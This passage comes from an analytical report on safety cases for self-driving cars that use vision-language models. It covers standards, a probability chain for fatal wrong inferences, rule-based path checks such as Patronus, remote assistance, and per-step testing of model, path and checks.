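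ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to machine learning. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component, suitable training and test data, and an argument that the component meets its requirements. UL 4600 (2020), an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole system and an independent assessment of that case. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show after release that an assumption was wrong, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance.

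These standards apply to wrong inferences, but none of them includes a method for testing for one in a language model. An engineer can record "cones beside an apparently open lane" as a triggering condition after seeing it cause a failure, but nobody can list in advance everything that might lead a model to expect an open lane. The standards also don't settle whether a model's reasoning text is acceptable evidence of why the car acted.

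*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* places driving features that use VLMs outside the scope of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 because the standards give little concrete guidance on testing them. This claim seems too strong for ISO 21448, and the paper supports it with a 2018 analysis of ISO 26262.

UN working groups have started to consider AI more directly. In October 2026 Japan proposed identifying the problems of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task, before drafting any amendments. Its paper mentions hidden decision-making, results that are hard to reproduce, and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. The Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its AI instead of testing the AI in each product and re-approving each model update. This would be practical for companies that update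 often, but such an audit could easily have missed the fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall, which a single software release introduced.

### The argument as a chain

For a wrong inference to kill someone, several things have to happen in turn. The car meets a rare scene, the model misreads it, the error reaches the planned path, the checks let the path through, and the result is fatal. Multiplying the rates gives

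deaths per mile = scenes per mile × *P*(wrong inference) × *P*(reaches path) × *P*(checks miss it) × *P*(death)

Each probability assumes that the steps before it have happened. The values below are illustrative.

| Step | Assumed rate | Number in 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| The car meets a rare scene | One per 10,000 miles | 10,000 |
| The model draws a wrong inference | 1% | 100 |
| The error reaches the path | 50% | 50 |
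| The checks miss it | 10% | 5 |
| Somebody dies | 5% | 0.25 |

The result is 0.25 deaths per 100 million miles, a little under a quarter of the 2025 US rate of 1.10 for human drivers. Deaths from every other cause would add to this figure. If the checks share the model's error and miss everything, the figure rises to 2.5, more than twice the human rate.

A developer who uses the checks' average miss rate across all bad paths could easily underestimate the rate for wrong inferences. Suppose that invented and missed objects cause 90% of bad paths, and that the checks catch all of these. Wrong inferences cause the other 10%, and the checks catch none. Testing the checks on all bad paths would give a miss rate of 10%, but the rate for wrong inferences is 100%.

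Existing studies measure only parts of the chain:

- **Scenes.** Waymo's reviewers kept about one mile in 3,000 when they searched driving logs for rare scenes. One scene per 10,000 miles is therefore plausible, at least for scenes that a search can find.
- **Wrong inferences.** Nobody has published a rate for a representative sample of rare road scenes. Tests on difficult material give much higher figures than 1%. Yu and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in 43 of 150 texts from Alpamayo 1.5, and the best score on *CDH-Bench*'s multiple-choice questions about odd pictures still left 18% wrong.
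- **Reaching the path.** Experiments that replace the reasoning text show that an error can reach the path, but not how often a natural one does.
- **Checks.** None of the studies described so far measures how often a car's checks miss a wrong inference.
- **Deaths.** Waymo reported no collisions in its 24 entries into closed freeway lanes. If the entries were independent, the upper bound on the chance of a collision would be about 12% per entry. They came in clusters, so the true bound is higher.

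With a 20% rate of wrong inference, the chain gives 5 deaths per 100 million miles even if the checks catch nine errors in ten. If each of the five inputs could independently be wrong by a factor of three, the result could typically be wrong by a factor of about 12. The calculation is therefore a poor way to prove that a car is safe, but it is useful for finding the step where better evidence or a better safeguard would help most.

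### What a check on the path can see

A rule-based check can reduce the number of errors that get through. Pal (2026), in *Patronus*, describes one in detail. It rejects a path if any point on it comes too close to an obstacle:

distance < *w*<sub>car</sub> + *w*<sub>obstacle</sub> + 0.40 + 0.05*v*

Here *w* is half the width of the car or obstacle in metres, and *v* is the car's speed in metres per second. At 30 km/h, the centre of the car has to stay about 1.75 metres from the edge of any obstacle. The table applies this kind of check to several errors.

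| Error | Resulting path | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a pedestrian | Swerves towards a car in the next lane | Rejected |
| The model invents a pedestrian | Stops on an empty road | Accepted |
| The model misses a cyclist | Passes through the cyclist | Rejected if another sensor detects the cyclist |
| The model reads a closed lane as open | Continues along the empty lane | Accepted |
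| The model reads an officer's "stop" as "go" | Crosses an empty junction | Accepted |

A geometric check may reject a path that would touch a cone, but it doesn't test whether the cones close the lane. Once the car is past them, or if only a sign marks the closure, a path along the closed lane may pass the check. A traffic-law check will repeat the model's mistake if it gets its closure data from the model that misread the cones. A road authority's list of planned works would be more independent, though it wouldn't include a lane that police had just closed.

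### Patronus and other hybrid designs

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, warns that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car can't "hit refresh". Thirumalai argues against relying on a single end-to-end system. Waymo has a commercial interest in the alternative, but the argument is reasonable, and hybrid designs such as Patronus follow the same principle.

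Patronus combines a conventional planner with Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator. Twenty times a second, the planner prepares up to six options, such as keeping to the lane, moving slightly to one side or making an emergency stop. It removes any option that fails the clearance check. Alpamayo then chooses from the rest, and the system ignores the path Alpamayo generates. The model can slow the car but can't make it exceed the planner's target speed. A separate veto is meant to block a risky request, such as sudden acceleration, unless the positions of other vehicles justify it.

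This limits the effects of a hallucination, but it doesn't prevent a wrong choice among acceptable options. At a closed lane with no obstacle in it, both "keep to the lane" and "stop" pass the clearance check. Patronus also ranks its rules, with traffic law below the protection of life, but the traffic-law level currently only issues warnings about red lights and speeding and doesn't check for closures.

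Pal audited 36 simulated drives totalling 33 minutes. The veto never triggered, because the software converted braking and swerving requests into ordinary menu options before they reached it. The car kept to its lane 91% of the time and spent 23% of the time waiting for a plan to get out of a deadlock. It got such a plan in only three of eight deadlocks. The software also lost correct reasoning before it reached the controls. It looked for exact keywords, so it didn't recognise "Nudge to the right" as a request to move right.

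The audit shows why a safety case needs evidence that a safeguard works as well as a description of it. It can't provide a miss rate for the chain because the veto received no requests. The simulator also gave the planner perfect information, including the positions of pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles, so the planner's clearance check would perform worse on a real road.

Alpamayo took 8 to 24 seconds to answer on the consumer graphics card that Pal used. Pal plans to discard answers that arrive too late, using the rule

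time left = shortest time in which another road user could reach the car − time the model took

If another car could arrive in 5 seconds and the model took 11 seconds to answer, the system would ignore the answer. This protects well against moving traffic. But nothing is approaching in an empty closed lane, so the system could keep treating an outdated "the lane is open" as valid for a long time.

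### Remote help and narrower limits

A remote worker can recognise a closed lane that the car has misread, but getting the worker to look in time is difficult. A UK paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs defines remote assistance as a person supplying information while the car continues to drive itself. If the car asks for help only when it is uncertain, a confident wrong inference produces no request. Even if it does ask, a car at 105 km/h travels almost 300 metres if the worker takes ten seconds to reply. The UK paper also suggests possible new requirements for what a car must do when expected support doesn't arrive, which would have mattered during the San Francisco power cut.

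Remote staff can do more about repeated failures. If they notice the first car entering a closure, they can route the rest of the fleet around it. This doesn't protect the road crew from the first car, but it could reduce seven entries to one.

Narrowing the operational design domain works at the start of the chain by keeping the car away from scenes it might misread, so the developer doesn't have to understand the model's error. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways is an example. If a restriction cuts rare scenes from one per 10,000 miles to one per 50,000, the estimated number of deaths also falls by four fifths, provided the remaining scenes are no more dangerous.

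Developers define a driving system's operating limits by factors such as road type, location, speed and weather, so they can exclude freeways or flooded districts but not every road where an officer might start directing traffic. One of the UK's draft principles requires a car to recognise its own limits, which is hard when the model classifies an unusual scene as normal. Excluding freeways also sends cars onto city streets, where there are more pedestrians.

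### Qualifying a model before it drives

Developers can also reject unsuitable models before installing them. *Towards Systematic Qualification*, published in September 2026, proposes a repeatable test for this. The researchers took 1,000 daytime images from Boston and had two people label the cars, buses, trucks, bicycles, motorcycles, pedestrians and traffic lights relevant to the driver. Three VLMs then listed the same kinds of object. Software compared the lists and calculated

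error rate = (invented objects + missed objects) ÷ all objects on either list

For example, if an image contains two cars and a pedestrian, and the model reports a car and a bus, it has invented one object and missed two. The combined list has four objects, so the error rate is 75%.

| Model | Perfect lists | Average error rate | Invented objects | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 73.3% | 1,418 | 2,862 |
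| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 50.8% | 154 | 2,123 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 28.7% | 41.0% | 252 | 1,591 |

All three models missed far more objects than they invented. GPT-4.5-preview had the lowest error rate but invented more objects than GPT-4o, so the better choice depends on how the car responds to each kind of error. The researchers' run-time self-check was barely better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 53%. That figure may be unreliable, because LLaVA has 690 correct answers in the self-check results but only 78 perfect lists in the main results.

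These models are old, and current ones would probably do much better. The more lasting weakness is that the test covers only objects, and its list has no cones, barriers or police officers. A model could score 100% and still mistake a closed lane for an open one. The researchers also don't set a minimum score for using a model in a car.

The method would be easy to extend. The model could report whether each lane is open, who a signal is meant for and what the car must do, instead of listing objects. People would label the right answers in advance, and software could score the model's answers against these as consistently as it scores objects.

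### A test for each link

Each step in the chain needs a test that can expose a failure at that step.

| Step | Suitable test | What an easier test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting a rare scene | People review random stretches of fleet video | A search using the car's own labels skips scenes that the car misread as normal |
| Wrong inference | Pairs of real scenes with similar cones, where the lane is open in one and closed in the other | A model that always answers "open" does well on ordinary roads |
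| Reaching the path | Engineers replace the model's text or hint and compare the paths | Text and path can agree because both depend on the same images |
| Passing the checks | Engineers submit paths that are clear of obstacles but wrong | Paths that hit something test only the geometry |
| Causing harm | Closed-loop simulation with road crews and traffic that reacts, compared with incident records | An open-loop test stops before anyone is hurt |

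Testing each step separately takes far fewer trials than estimating the death rate from driving. Suppose a model interprets 299 independent closures correctly, which puts an upper bound of 1% on wrong inferences. Suppose the checks also stop all 29 wrong paths they are tested on, which puts an upper bound of 10% on misses. The developer can skip testing how often a wrong inference leads to a wrong path by assuming that it always does. If the scene rate and the 5% chance of death are right, wrong inferences cause at most 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. Showing this by driving would take about 600 million miles without a death from this cause.

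If the checks stop none of the 29 paths, which is quite likely for an empty closed lane, the bound is 5 deaths per 100 million miles. To bring the bound back to 0.5, the developer would have to show that the model misreads no more than one closure in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 closures without an error. Alternatively, the developer could keep the car off roads where such closures are common.

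The 29 wrong paths should come from the model's own mistakes where possible. Engineers can produce them faster by inserting false text, but the path generator may still produce the right path from the images. When the model makes the error itself, its internal state may also be wrong, so inserted text may affect the path less than a natural error would. Natural errors are slower to collect, since finding 29 at a 1% error rate takes about 2,900 scenes.

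Engineers should also run the complete system on some of the same scenes and record every step, because separate tests can't show whether the model and the checks fail at the same closures. A regulator or independent assessor could keep some scenes from unfamiliar cities secret until the test.

After a model update, the developer would need to repeat the tests of the model, the path and the checks. The estimates of how often scenes occur and how much harm follows could still apply if the car drives on the same roads in the same way as before. This is a practical advantage over counting miles, because the developer could keep some of the evidence after an update.

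Once the cars are on the road, safety performance indicators can test the safety argument's assumptions. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs examined two indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.88, and time to collision with an AUROC of 0.83. Both measure how close the car is to hitting something, so neither would detect a car travelling alone down a closed lane. To catch wrong inferences, a developer would also have to count how often cars enter closures or disobey hand signals, even when they are not close to hitting anything.
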